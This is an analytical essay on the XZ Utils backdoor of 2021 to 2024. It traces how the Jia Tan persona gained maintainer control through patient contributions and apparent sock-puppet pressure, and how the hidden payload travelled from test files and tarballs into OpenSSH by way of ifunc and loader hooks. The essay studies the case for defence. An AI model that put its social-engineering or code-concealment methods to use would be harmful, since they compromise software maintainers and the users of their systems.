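# The XZ Utils backdoor and patience as a separate dimension of attacker capability

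## Background: XZ Utils, open-source trust and what patience means here

Someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, in XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression programs that most Linux systems carry. Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first change on 29 October 2021 and by the end of 2022 could alter its code without anyone's approval. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which would have let the holder of a particular cryptographic key run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed these dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his machines had become slow, traced the cause to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the code was in development editions of Debian, Fedora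 and Ubuntu, three of the main versions of Linux. It had not reached the stable editions that most servers run, though Fedora and Ubuntu each had a new stable edition due in April.

### A small library in a great many places

XZ Utils makes files smaller without losing any of their contents. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. A file in that format takes up about 70% of the space it would need with the older gzip method, which is why XZ compression spread over the following decade. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the software that adopted it: the tools that install programs on Debian and Red Hat systems, a common compressed filesystem, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which uses it to unpack itself at startup.

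Programs that need compression can load liblzma, the main library in XZ Utils, instead of containing their own compression code. The library is then a dependency, meaning software that another program needs in order to build or run. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, so developers may not know every library their program loads or every program that loads their library. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to most Linux servers remotely, does not use liblzma directly. However, Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises a Linux machine's services, and the systemd library loaded liblzma. The login service therefore loaded a compression library because of a choice that neither OpenSSH's developers nor Collin had made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an earlier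 analysis that counted nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using XZ Utils.

XZ Utils was a quiet project with a single maintainer, Collin, and about ten active people in its chat channel, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which reconstructs the case from the project's code history, mail and GitHub records. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably chose the project partly for that reason. In June 2022, Collin reminded an impatient correspondent that XZ Utils was "an unpaid hobby project".

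### From a stranger's patch to a running server

An open-source project publishes its source code, the text programmers write, so that anyone can read it and propose improvements. In 2021, people who wanted to improve XZ Utils sent patches, or proposed changes, to a public mailing list. Collin reviewed the patches by reading and commenting on them, and merged those he was satisfied with into the repository, the project's shared and dated record of its code. Each change in that record is called a commit.

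Role titles vary from project to project. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* broadly defines a maintainer as someone who feels responsible for a project's direction. In XZ Utils, the maintainer decided what entered the project and published its releases. A contributor whom the maintainer trusts may receive commit access, which is permission to change the code directly, without someone else merging the change. Karl Fogel explains why projects restrict this access in *Committers*, part of Producing OSS, a handbook for people who run open-source projects. More people feel qualified to change a program than are qualified, so a project has to set standards instead of letting people judge their own ability.

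Maintainers decide whom to trust with a project mostly by looking at the person's work. Lins and colleagues compare this to "proof of stake", a scheme in which cryptocurrency users have influence in proportion to what they have put in. In open source, the stake is useful contributions. A determined group can easily contribute more than a single volunteer, so Lins and colleagues conclude that becoming a maintainer should require more than a sufficient investment of resources. A few communities do ask for more. Debian's package maintainers meet a newcomer in person and check physical proof of identity before vouching for the newcomer's cryptographic key. XZ Utils had no such step, and Collin knew Jia Tan only by an email address and a body of patches.

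Companies that buy software from a vendor can place their trust in the vendor, and can sue it if something goes wrong. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting of US government software-security staff. Participants said that with open source they have to trust the code and the process that delivered it, though they still wanted to know who the people behind it were.

Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble thousands of separate programs into a complete system, often build from a release tarball instead of the repository. A tarball is an archive of source code that a maintainer prepares for each version, and outsiders seldom look at it. It can differ from the repository for innocent reasons, because the packaging tools add files of their own, so someone who checks every commit may still not have read what the distributions compile. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in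 upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part of the backdoor existed only in the tarballs. Collin, who develops XZ Utils under the Tukaani project, states on the project's website that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored tarballs.

At the Debian distribution, a volunteer who looks after the package (not the project's own maintainer) then uploads the new version to an edition called unstable, where machines compile it automatically and adventurous users try it out. According to the Debian Handbook's *Lifecycle of a Release*, a program moves the package into the testing edition if it meets certain conditions, among them that it has no new critical bugs and has spent at least five days in unstable. Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing* gives the wait as two to ten days, depending on how urgent the uploader says the change is. About every two years, after a freeze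 during which each further change needs approval, the release manager decides that testing is ready and it becomes the next stable edition, which administrators install on their servers.

Fedora has a similar sequence, from a constantly changing edition called Rawhide to a beta and then a numbered release. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, sells businesses a related distribution that changes more slowly, Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

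XZ Utils 5.6.0 got partway along both routes. It entered Debian unstable on 26 February 2024. A revised package followed two days later and was in testing by 5 March, after close to the shortest stay that the handbook allows. Bonaccorso (2024) wrote in the Debian advisory *DSA 5649-1 xz-utils security update* that no stable version was known to be affected. Red Hat (2024) found the malicious libraries in the Fedora 40 beta, where the backdoor did not seem to work, but not in Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Christopher Robinson, who chaired a technical committee of the Open Source Security Foundation, was interviewed a month after the discovery for *The 5×5—The XZ backdoor* (Bansal and Scott, 2024). He thought that the enterprise editions would also have been affected "given more time".

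Time on this route also helps defenders. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions for *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*. Some of them regarded slow, staged releases as a passive defence, because the interval gives somebody a chance to look. The delay helps only if somebody does look, and Freund did so for reasons that had little to do with security.

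### Money, labour, skill and calendar time

An attacker who wants to repeat what Jia Tan did draws on four resources. Money pays for staff, equipment and bribes. Labour is the number of person-hours the operation takes. Technical skill is the ability to do what most programmers cannot, such as writing code that takes over part of a login service and hiding it in files that look like test data. Calendar time is how long the operation lasts, from first contact to use of the backdoor, regardless of how much work is done in that time.

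Accounts of the case tend not to separate patience from skill. Przymus and Durieux write of "a level of patience and sophistication" that got past the community's implicit trust mechanisms. The Intercept (2024) quoted an expert who was struck by how carefully the attacker hid the code and by the "sheer time taken to gain a reputation". Gaining a reputation may take very little of the skill needed to hide code well.

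Labour and calendar time are the easiest pair to confuse, since a long operation sounds like a large one. Suppose that a persona, an invented identity kept up over time, needs two hours of attention a week (an illustration, not an estimate of what Jia Tan spent). Over two years that comes to about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Twenty people could do that much work in little more than a day, but they could not build the reputation that quickly, because a maintainer's trust grows from seeing someone behave well month after month, and Collin had other things to do besides reviewing patches. Eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious, and a good deal of the other work seems to have been undemanding. Przymus and Durieux sorted every line that Jia Tan had changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. They suspect that many of the translations came from automatic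 tools or from other projects.

The four resources can partly substitute for one another. Money buys labour, and often skill. It may also let an attacker avoid the wait. Lins and colleagues point out that bribing an existing maintainer could cost less than building up a false one. Labour can shorten the wait too. In 2022 several accounts with no other visible online presence complained to Collin about his slowness and urged him to hand the project over. If they were sock puppets (personas that make one party's view look like the view of many), somebody was using a little extra labour to save calendar time.

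### Patience, persistence and duration

Patience here means the willingness and ability to let calendar time pass, under cover, before any payoff. Willingness depends on what the attacker wants and who is waiting for results. A criminal group that has to pay its members this month may be unwilling to spend two years on a compression library, even if it is rich and expert. Ability depends on keeping the operation funded, keeping a persona consistent when the people behind it change jobs, and avoiding mistakes that expose it. The definition includes cover because an attacker gains nothing by simply doing nothing for two years. Jia Tan spent the time corresponding with the people who could have exposed the operation, and is not known to have earned anything from it.

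Patience, as defined here, differs from the persistence in "advanced persistent threat" (APT), the security term for a capable group, often working for a state, that breaks into a network and stays there. Such a group may remain for years, but it can read mail and copy files from the first week. Patience concerns the period before the break-in, when the attacker's work yields nothing. One attacker may well have both, and the XZ Utils backdoor would have been an excellent tool for persistence if it had reached servers running stable Linux releases.

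The XZ Utils case also differs somewhat from the usual problem of an insider who goes bad. Aeva Black, then head of open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Bansal and Scott that guidance on insider threats looks for changes in someone's behaviour as that person turns against an organisation. Jia Tan came from outside and, as far as anyone can tell, already meant harm, so a manager watching for such a change would not have seen one.

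An observer can read dates off a mailing list but has to infer patience from them. Przymus and Durieux put the operation at 2.6 years, although their own dates, from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, give about 2.4, and we can't tell from either figure when the plan began. Lins and colleagues knew of nothing malicious in the earliest contributions. An honest volunteer who sold the account in 2023 would have left the same early patches. The pressure on Collin makes that explanation unlikely, because it began on 22 April 2022 with a complaint that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged. If the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, somebody was working towards control of the project at least 22 months before the first bad release. That is the safer figure for how long the attacker deliberately waited.

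### Three questions about patience

Whether patience is a distinct capability depends on whether analysts can describe it separately from money, labour and skill, whether it varies independently of them among real attackers, and whether it can wholly or partly replace them.

The answers matter to AI laboratories because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model. Laboratories also run a lot of software written by strangers. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, told Bansal and Scott that common low-level components had become "stepping stones to the internal networks of corporations and governments".

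Description, the least demanding of the three, requires a way to record how long an attacker can wait without assuming how rich or skilled the attacker is. Some threat scales, including the five classes that the research organisation RAND defined, rank operations from those of amateurs up to the top priorities of states. If a long time horizon appears on such a scale only as one of the marks of a high class, an analyst has no suitable class for a poor attacker with plenty of time.

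Patient attackers with little money or skill may not exist, so the claim that patience varies independently of either needs its own evidence. If everyone who waits for years turns out to be a well-funded state agency, a separate measure of patience would be correct but nearly useless, because an attacker's budget would be enough to predict their patience. The evidence would have to be cases of people with little money or skill who still spend years under cover, or of rich and expert organisations that will not.

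Whether patience can replace other capabilities matters most to anyone deciding what to defend against, and the evidence from the XZ case is mixed. By waiting, Jia Tan gained a position from which to create a flaw, whereas another attacker might have had to find or buy a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it). But writing the backdoor still took skill, and a less skilled attacker with the same access would have had to plant something cruder. Much of the waiting may also have been unnecessary. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, recalled earlier cases in which overworked owners had made attackers maintainers simply because the attackers asked.

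## Mailing lists and commits: how the persona gained control of the project

The account behind the Jia Tan persona is older than its first contact with XZ Utils. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, says the account was created on 26 January 2021 on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. That year the account sent a change to libarchive, a library that reads and writes archive files, replacing a function that prints text safely with a variant long considered less secure. On a Fedora mailing list, James (2024) pointed out that the account had sent libarchive nothing since November 2021. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes Ars Technica's view that the change looks suspicious in retrospect, though nobody noticed at the time. A careless newcomer could have made the same change,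 so it is weak evidence that the plan already existed.

The patch that Jia Tan sent to XZ Utils on 29 October 2021 added a small file that set how text editors format the project's code. Another patch, a month later, addressed a build problem. Jia Tan also began reviewing other people's code. Przymus and Durieux date the first review to 12 November and thought the reviews reasonable, even where the code was fairly complicated. The project's mailing list had been active at the start of 2021 but then slowed, so a competent volunteer who arrived that autumn had little competition for Collin's attention. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit with Jia Tan's email address. It made the library check for missing settings before using them.

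### Eight weeks of complaints

On 19 April 2022, Jia Tan sent the list a patch for converting compression settings to and from text. Eight days later, someone using the name Jigar Kumar replied that the work was good but users would wait years for it at the project's pace. By then, Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox's chronology, dates this first complaint to 22 April. However, Securelist reprints Kumar's messages with their time stamps, and the earliest is from 27 April. The words Cox quotes come from a message sent the next day. Using 27 April is safer, and it makes the shortest defensible estimate of how long the attacker deliberately waited just under 22 months.

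On 19 May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether XZ for Java, a separate version written in another programming language, still had a maintainer. Collin apologised the same day. He wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future, because his own resources were too limited and something had to change in the long term.

Kumar became harsher on 7 June, writing in Ens's thread that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer, and that the current one had lost interest. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that "longterm mental health issues" and some other things had limited his ability to care. He also pointed out that he did this work unpaid. Six days later Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health, told him to be aware of his limits and asked why he did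 not pass on one of the two versions. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why he could not commit the patch himself. Collin replied on 29 June that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change of maintainership was in progress.

Ens had complained on the list about the Java version, yet his first suggestion was that Collin give up the C version, which Linux distributions use. Jia Tan, the new maintainer, did very little work on the Java version. Ecosyste.ms' *XZ for Java*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, lists 4 of the 331 commits under Jia Tan's name.

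Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan in reply to a fairly polite question, after two complaints from Kumar but before any of the hostile messages. He may already have decided to share the work with the only person offering to do it, which makes Cox's claim that the pressure worked less certain. Over the next six weeks, though, Collin went from describing the change as a future possibility to describing it as nearly complete. The harshest messages came during those weeks and probably hastened the decision, but nobody can say by how much because Collin and Jia Tan were also talking in private.

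Collin had also tried to do exactly what experienced developers advise overloaded maintainers to do, Russ Allbery wrote in Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a mailing-list thread from the days after the backdoor was discovered. They advise taking on a co-maintainer and not holding up work for lack of time to vet every detail. Allbery thought that maintainers often refuse co-maintainers because they fear this outcome, and that their refusal forces other people to start a rival copy of the project.

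### Which accounts are only suspected

Only Jia Tan's name is attached to malicious code. The evidence against Kumar and Ens is circumstantial, though there is a fair amount of it. Cox relays journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in the lists of stolen accounts that circulate after data breaches. Securelist noticed that the three personas used similarly constructed addresses at free email services and made similar mistakes in English. Some of the supporting accounts used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service that attaches a dated key to each address. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the keys dated from the day of the user's first post or a few days before it. People can generate new keys for an old address, so the accounts may have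 been older than their keys.

Przymus and Durieux tested statistically for coordination between accounts and found no direct links. They also counted eight new people on the mailing list during the pressure campaign, six of whom were active only in that period. Someone who appeared, complained and disappeared was therefore less unusual on this list than they seem in retellings that omit the other participants. Securelist includes coincidence among its possible explanations: Jia Tan may have earned the position honestly, Kumar and Ens may have just been irritable users, and a small team may have gained control of Jia Tan early in 2024.

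That explanation requires a good deal of luck, including two irritable users who appeared within a month of each other, pressed for the same change of maintainer, and left no trace elsewhere. Kumar and Ens therefore seem likely to have been sock puppets. The participant who replied to Allbery in the Debian thread called Kumar "a likely fake person" but only wondered whether Ens was one too. Ens did write again in March 2024, while the backdoor was spreading, to ask Collin about progress on the Java version.

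Suspicion also falls on Hans Jansen, who contributed code in 2023, and on an account with no credible history whose request prompted the project to move its website. In the hurried last weeks before the discovery, several more unknown accounts urged Debian to accept the new version.

It is a separate question how many people were behind these names. The XZ Utils authors file now lists Jia Tan as a co-maintainer from 2022 to 2024 and mentions "the team behind him", but gives no evidence that there was a team. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of several authors in Jia Tan's GitHub writing. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary, and used a program to group the texts by similarity. Two groups fitted best, one common in early 2023 and the other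 from the middle of that year, which they took as a hint that two people had shared the account. This is weak evidence, because the method will divide any body of text into groups, and one person's writing would also change as they moved from welcoming contributors to turning down requests.

### Small jobs that carried authority

After June 2022, Jia Tan took over the project's chores one by one. Most looked like favours to a tired maintainer, and most gave the persona some control over what other people would see or receive.

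By 27 September Jia Tan was telling the mailing list what the next major version, 5.4.0, would contain and keeping the list of problems to fix before its release. This gave the persona a say in the project's timetable, which Kumar had complained about. On 30 November Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with a shared one that reached them both, and named the two of them as the project's maintainers. When the project opened on GitHub in December, Jia Tan put his own address on the form for reporting problems. In March 2023 he did the same at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed data to open-source programs to find what breaks them. Reports of anything odd in XZ Utils, whether from people or automated tests, were now likely to reach Jia Tan. Collin still received mail sent to the shared address, so Jia Tan could not suppress every report, but he could expect to hear of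 problems early and to be the one who explained them.

On 30 December 2022 Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, the earliest proof that he had commit access. Collin kept reading his work. In the commit-by-commit review that he later published on the Tukaani site, Collin marks most of Jia Tan's changes as fine and notes the ones he cleaned up or reversed at the time. He considered some additions from March 2023 useless but accepted them: "He kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in." These additions were harmless matters of taste, but Jia Tan had learned that Collin would let a change through when arguing about it took more effort than the change seemed worth.

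The move to GitHub is the hardest step to reconstruct because the sources conflict. Przymus and Durieux say that Jia Tan created both the project's repository there and the organisation, the shared account that owns it, on 12 December 2022, and so gained ownership of the project. But Ecosyste.ms' *XZ Utils* gives the repository's creation date as 18 October, and Cox says Jia Tan joined the organisation ten days later. If both are right, somebody else, presumably Collin, set up the organisation, and 12 December is when the project moved there publicly. In either case, Jia Tan gained a great deal of influence over the place where contributors now met, but he didn't gain all of the project. According to Collin's statement on the Tukaani site, only Collin ever had access to the original website and the repositories hosted there.

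Jia Tan gained control over releases in stages. The backdoor would need this control because part of it existed only in the release tarballs. In January 2023 he began announcing new versions. In March he marked version 5.4.2 in the repository with his cryptographic signature, but Collin built and signed the tarball that people downloaded. From version 5.4.3 Jia Tan built and signed the tarballs as well. Linux distributions check these signatures against a stored key. Persson worked out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora had added Jia Tan's key when it updated to 5.4.3 on 4 May 2023. He also noticed that tarballs signed with this key were on the original website. Only Collin could upload files there, so he must have been passing on Jia Tan's releases.

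Collin also checked the release archives that Jia Tan made. He noticed that one of the compressed files for 5.4.4 was far too large and had Jia Tan make it again. The 5.4.5 archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions, which suggested that Jia Tan had built it with the standard command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit to this simple mistake, even though doing so would have been the easiest way to stop Collin's questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built on his own machine, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. If Jia Tan had hidden something in that archive, the comparison would very likely have exposed it.

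The last of these steps came on 19 January 2024, when Jia Tan moved the XZ Utils website to GitHub's hosting service, where he could edit it. Collin presumably approved, since the new address was in a domain he controlled.

### The Hans Jansen patches

On 22 June 2023 a newcomer called Hans Jansen sent two patches to make one of the library's routine calculations slightly faster. The patches used ifunc ("indirect function"), a feature that lets a program choose between several versions of a function at startup, depending on the machine's processor. The program makes this choice before the system locks the table that tells it where its functions are. Code that runs at that moment can alter the table, as the backdoor later did.

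Jia Tan welcomed the proposal, and merged the code after Collin reworked it. Two weeks later, Jia Tan turned ifunc off in the version that OSS-Fuzz tested, saying it clashed with one of the testing tools. Cox thinks this change may have been harmless in itself, although it also stopped Google's service from testing the part of the library that the backdoor would use.

Jansen's patches served a real purpose, and Przymus and Durieux leave open whether they were an honest improvement. But Jansen had a recently created GitHub account, made no other contribution to XZ Utils, and reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored version, a request that is difficult to explain innocently. James quotes Richard Jones, who thought that neither "Jia Tan" nor "Hans Jansen" was a real person's name. The project seems to have taken longer to decide how to regard Jansen. One edition of the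 XZ Utils authors' file, written after the discovery, still thanks him for his work on speed, and another leaves him out. Collin has since removed ifunc from the software.

An attacker who already had commit access did not need a second persona to add this code. Using one may have been a precaution, since it let Jia Tan appear only as the colleague who approved an unusual feature that an outsider had submitted and Collin had improved.

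### What the counts can and cannot tell

Przymus and Durieux wanted to describe all of this activity, not just the suspicious parts. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events such as comments and reviews, and 307 mailing-list messages. They also searched a public database of data breaches for the 62 email addresses they found. They labelled the interactions by hand and used a program to label 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translation.

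They divide the operation into five phases. In the first, from October 2021, Jia Tan offered small patches and reviews. The second starts with the first accepted work in February 2022 and includes the pressure campaign. The third starts with the public move to GitHub in December 2022, the fourth with the ifunc patches in June 2023, and the fifth with the first malicious commit in January 2024. Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022, mostly did maintenance in 2023, and returned to writing code in early 2024.

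XZ Utils improved under this arrangement. In the second phase, Collin and Jia Tan thanked contributors in 65 commits, more than in any previous year (the median was 16). The move to GitHub then brought in experienced developers, most of whom had accounts that long predated the operation. Collin was therefore right about the quality of the help he was getting. Jia Tan made hundreds of useful commits and only eight malicious ones, all eight of them late, so a reviewer in 2023 could have read everything Jia Tan had written without finding the backdoor.

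Przymus and Durieux suspected that Jia Tan used automatic tools for the translations, because they covered more languages than one person was likely to know. Collin's review suggests another explanation for at least some of them. XZ Utils gets its translations from the Translation Project, a volunteer network, and a maintainer copies the finished files into the repository, often after adjusting the spacing. The maintainer then gets credit for thousands of lines in languages he can't read. Collin checked the translations and found nothing wrong with them.

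Authorship is unclear in other commits too. Collin wrote nearly all of one new compression filter in a commit that included Jia Tan's work, and the two sometimes entered changes under each other's names by agreement. This also weakens a comparison by Welsh and colleagues, who found that Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time he edited a file, compared with 47 for Collin. They treat the difference as a possible warning sign, but copied translations and generated documents could account for much of it, and both averages have a very wide spread.

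Even so, the documentation and translation helped make the persona look dependable, and Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make such work even easier.

Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that they studied a single case, knowing how it ended and without access to the private messages. Some of the most important conversations are missing. Evan Boehs notes in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan was present in the project's chat channel, but Przymus and Durieux had only part of the channel's history. One case can prove that a route exists and show which safeguards failed, but it can't show how many similar attempts maintainers have turned away or how long a stranger normally takes to win commit access. Nobody can re-run 2022 without Kumar and Ens to find out whether they mattered.

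### Where the two timelines disagree

Cox and Przymus and Durieux give different dates for several milestones. In most cases they are dating different events.

| Milestone | Cox | Przymus and Durieux |
|---|---|---|
| First authored commit | 7 February 2022: Collin merged it | 21 January 2022: probably when Jia Tan wrote it |
| First release | 18 March 2023: Jia Tan signed version 5.4.2 in the repository | 13 December 2022: probably version 5.4.0, planned for that month |
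| First backdoor commit | 23 February 2024: the hidden program entered the repository | 22 January 2024: a change that prepared the way for it |

The commit dates differ because the version-control software records when someone wrote a change separately from when it entered the repository. Przymus and Durieux also date the first accepted commit that Jia Tan helped with to 22 February 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Cox's date, but the two-week difference doesn't matter here.

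For releases, the step that mattered was gaining the ability to ship an altered tarball. Jia Tan had that ability by about the beginning of May 2023, later than either timeline implies. Cox says that Jia Tan built 5.4.2, but Collin, who was there, says that he built it himself. Jia Tan may have published 5.4.0 on GitHub in December 2022, but Collin's list of the archives that Jia Tan made before the attack contains only 5.2.12 and versions 5.4.3 to 5.4.6.

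Collin's review supports the earlier date for the backdoor. He identifies a January 2024 commit, made within days of the website move, as the first to prepare for it.

### Patient, but not slow

The security analyst known as the grugq has called the operation patient but not slow, because Jia Tan rose quickly from newcomer to maintainer. The dates support this. Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer eight months after the first patch. Direct commits followed at fourteen months and signed releases at eighteen. There are no figures here for how long honest contributors wait at projects of this size, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, a stranger was running much of the project within a year and a half, even though, if Kumar is to be believed, a patch could sit on the mailing list for years.

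If the complaints were part of the operation, they were an attempt to speed it up further. An attacker who is willing to wait for years can still try to avoid unnecessary delay.

Nearly 28 months passed between the first patch and the release of version 5.6.0. Jia Tan spent about eighteen of them acquiring the access that the attack required. That is a fair estimate of how long it took to gain trust, though the pressure may have sped up the process, and a less exhausted maintainer might have taken longer to grant access. For the remaining nine or ten months, Jia Tan could change the code and build the archives, but did nothing malicious with either power until late January.

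Patience is only one possible explanation for those months, though they look like the clearest evidence of it in the affair, because an attacker in a hurry could have struck in the summer of 2023. The ifunc code was not in place until late June, and the calculations that relied on it were still changing in October, so the attacker may have spent those months finishing the backdoor. Another possible reason for the delay is that Collin was still inspecting the archives closely enough to notice wrong file permissions. Przymus and Durieux infer from the dates alone that the attacker was aiming for the Red Hat and Debian releases due in spring 2024, which would make the delay a matter of scheduling.

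Each explanation implies a different amount of patience. If the backdoor was finished by mid-2023, the attacker left it unused for more than half a year while continuing to answer bug reports. If it was finished only in January, the attacker used it almost at once, and had spent most of the wait gaining Collin's trust and waiting for the programmers to finish. The repository shows when the code was added, but not when anyone began writing it.

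## The recovered code: how the backdoor worked and how it was found

The backdoor consisted of a compiled program that took over part of the login service, and a chain of scripts that inserted this program into liblzma while a Linux distribution was building its package. Cox explained the scripts line by line in *The xz attack shell script* (2024). Kaspersky's researchers analyzed the compiled program in Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* and a sequel, *Hook analysis*. Their work also gives some idea of how long the attacker had the backdoor ready before using it, which can't be determined from the project's records alone.

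### From a test file into the library

Developers of a compression library need damaged and unusual files to test how it handles them. XZ Utils had a directory of such files long before Jia Tan arrived. A note in it said that many were handmade, so there was no better source than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened one would expect to see meaningless bytes. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added two files that held the backdoor, one labelled as a corrupt archive and the other as a large valid one. Freund wrote in his disclosure that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. Collin's review on the Tukaani site makes a small correction to this. The project's test script did try to decompress them, because it picks up every file in the directory.

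The files were harmless without a trigger, which Jia Tan put only in the release tarballs. The trigger was an altered copy of a standard helper file for the GNU build tools, and such files normally appear only in tarballs. Jia Tan had raised the file's version number, updated its copyright year and added some obscure lines. The archives that GitHub generates directly from the repository did not contain the trigger.

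A week earlier, Jia Tan had configured the version-control software to ignore this helper file. Lins and colleagues call that change an essential preparation for the attack. Collin considers the change itself correct, because the build tools generate this file and several others like it.

When a distribution built the package, the altered helper searched the source code for a marker that identified the "corrupt" archive. It reversed a simple swap of byte values in the archive and decompressed the result into a short script. This script repeatedly discarded one kilobyte of the other test file and kept the next two, then decoded the kept pieces into a longer script. The longer script changed the instructions for compiling liblzma, extracted the backdoor program from the same test file and linked it into the library under a name that resembled the project's own checksum code. It also removed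 one underscore from the name of a function that liblzma calls to check the processor's features, so the library called the backdoor's function instead of the real one.

All this happened only on Linux machines with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors and the GNU compiler and linker, and only while building a Debian package or an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to hinder investigators. Anyone who compiled XZ Utils by hand to look for the problem would have got a clean library.

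### Acting before the table was locked

On these distributions, OpenSSH loaded liblzma through the systemd library, which also loaded two other compression libraries. In an exchange on a Fedora mailing list, one member asked why, and Red Hat's Richard Jones (2024) called it "a very real issue".

OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma to compress anything, so most code in the library would never have run. The backdoor got around this with the ifunc feature, which makes the loader run some of the library's code to choose between versions of a function. The loader is the part of the operating system that fills in the table of function addresses. Many distributions make it do this at startup and then lock the table, so that an attacker who later finds a memory error can't redirect any functions. This security measure guaranteed that the hidden code would run in time to change the table, and then locked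 the change in place. If a packager had not turned the measure on for liblzma, the build script did so.

The library had two checksum functions that used ifunc. At the first, the backdoor only increased a counter. At the second, it checked that it was inside the OpenSSH server and that nobody was running the server from a terminal or with certain debugging settings. Kaspersky's researchers also found a kill switch, a setting with a long nonsense name that made the backdoor stop. If these checks passed, the backdoor used one of the loader's auditing features to track function addresses as the loader resolved them. When the loader reached the function that OpenSSH uses to check RSA signatures, the backdoor substituted its own address and removed the auditing hook.

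### A check that only one key could pass

People can log in to an SSH server with a cryptographic key or certificate instead of a password, and the server then checks a signature. To use the backdoor, the attacker would have connected with a certificate in which the large number that normally makes up an RSA key contained an encrypted command. The substituted function decrypted the command and checked its signature against a public key inside the backdoor, so only someone with the matching private key could use it. Freund's trace shows the backdoor calling the real cryptographic library, presumably for the normal check, so the login seems to have continued as usual for everyone else.

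The signature also covered a fingerprint of the target server, so a researcher who recorded the attacker's traffic could not have replayed it against another machine. Kaspersky's researchers had trouble finding the public key because the backdoor's author had spread it over 456 ordinary-looking machine instructions, each encoding one bit.

Kaspersky's *Hook analysis* found that one of the backdoor's instructions ran any command the attacker chose, and that others let the attacker log in with any password or a fake key. The backdoor could also suppress the server's log messages and replace records of successful logins with records of failed ones. In the first days after the disclosure, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had described it as a way to run commands remotely, not to bypass the login.

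This makes it harder to be sure that nobody used the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which someone did, but an administrator who searched an infected server's logs might have found nothing unusual. A better reason to think it went unused is that it had reached few machines that an attacker of this kind was likely to care about.

### Where the skill went

Kaspersky's researchers concluded that the attacker knew the internals of OpenSSH and the standard C library extremely well and was expert at disguising code. Even so, the attack did not need a zero-day. Jia Tan used test files, release tarballs, ifunc and the loader's auditing feature, all of which worked as designed. Jia Tan's access came from being a maintainer, who could add files that nobody could read and publish archives that distributions would build.

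In *What we know about the xz Utils backdoor* (Goodin, 2024), Valsorda calls the case a nightmare scenario: "malicious, competent, authorized upstream in a widely used library". ("Upstream" is the project from which distributions take their software.) Authorisation got the program onto other people's machines, while most of the competence went into keeping it hidden there and keeping other attackers from using it. A programmer with the same skill but no position in the project would have had no obvious way to deliver the program.

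The code also helps explain why Jia Tan waited months after first being able to attack, since at least some of that time went into development. The build script searched for particular names in the library's checksum code, and Collin was still moving that code around until 11 January 2024, so the attacker probably settled this part of the script less than seven weeks before the release. Collin also recalls that, in January, his remark about one of the compression settings gave Jia Tan "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". Much of the program may have been older, but Jia Tan was still changing it after the summer of 2023.

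Jia Tan also seems to have planned to stay. The build script in version 5.6.1 could find and run additional code in new test files, so the attacker could change the backdoor later without inventing a reason to replace existing files. In the last week of February, Jia Tan put a stray full stop into another part of the build system, which disabled Landlock, a Linux feature that xz uses to limit its own access to files. This was unrelated to the OpenSSH attack, and Cox could not tell what it was for. On 20 March, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's XZ code too. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm, but the role would have been useful to Jia Tan later. An attacker who intended to use the persona only once would have had little need for any of this.

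### From release to disclosure

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February, and users of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, began to see crashes the same day. These came from an honest mistake in the new ifunc code, since Gentoo's version of OpenSSH does not load liblzma. On 27 February Jia Tan began writing to Jones to ask him to put the new version in Fedora 40. Jones remembered him as "very insistent", but didn't find that strange at the time, because he had sent similar messages about his own programs and distributions usually welcome a keen developer.

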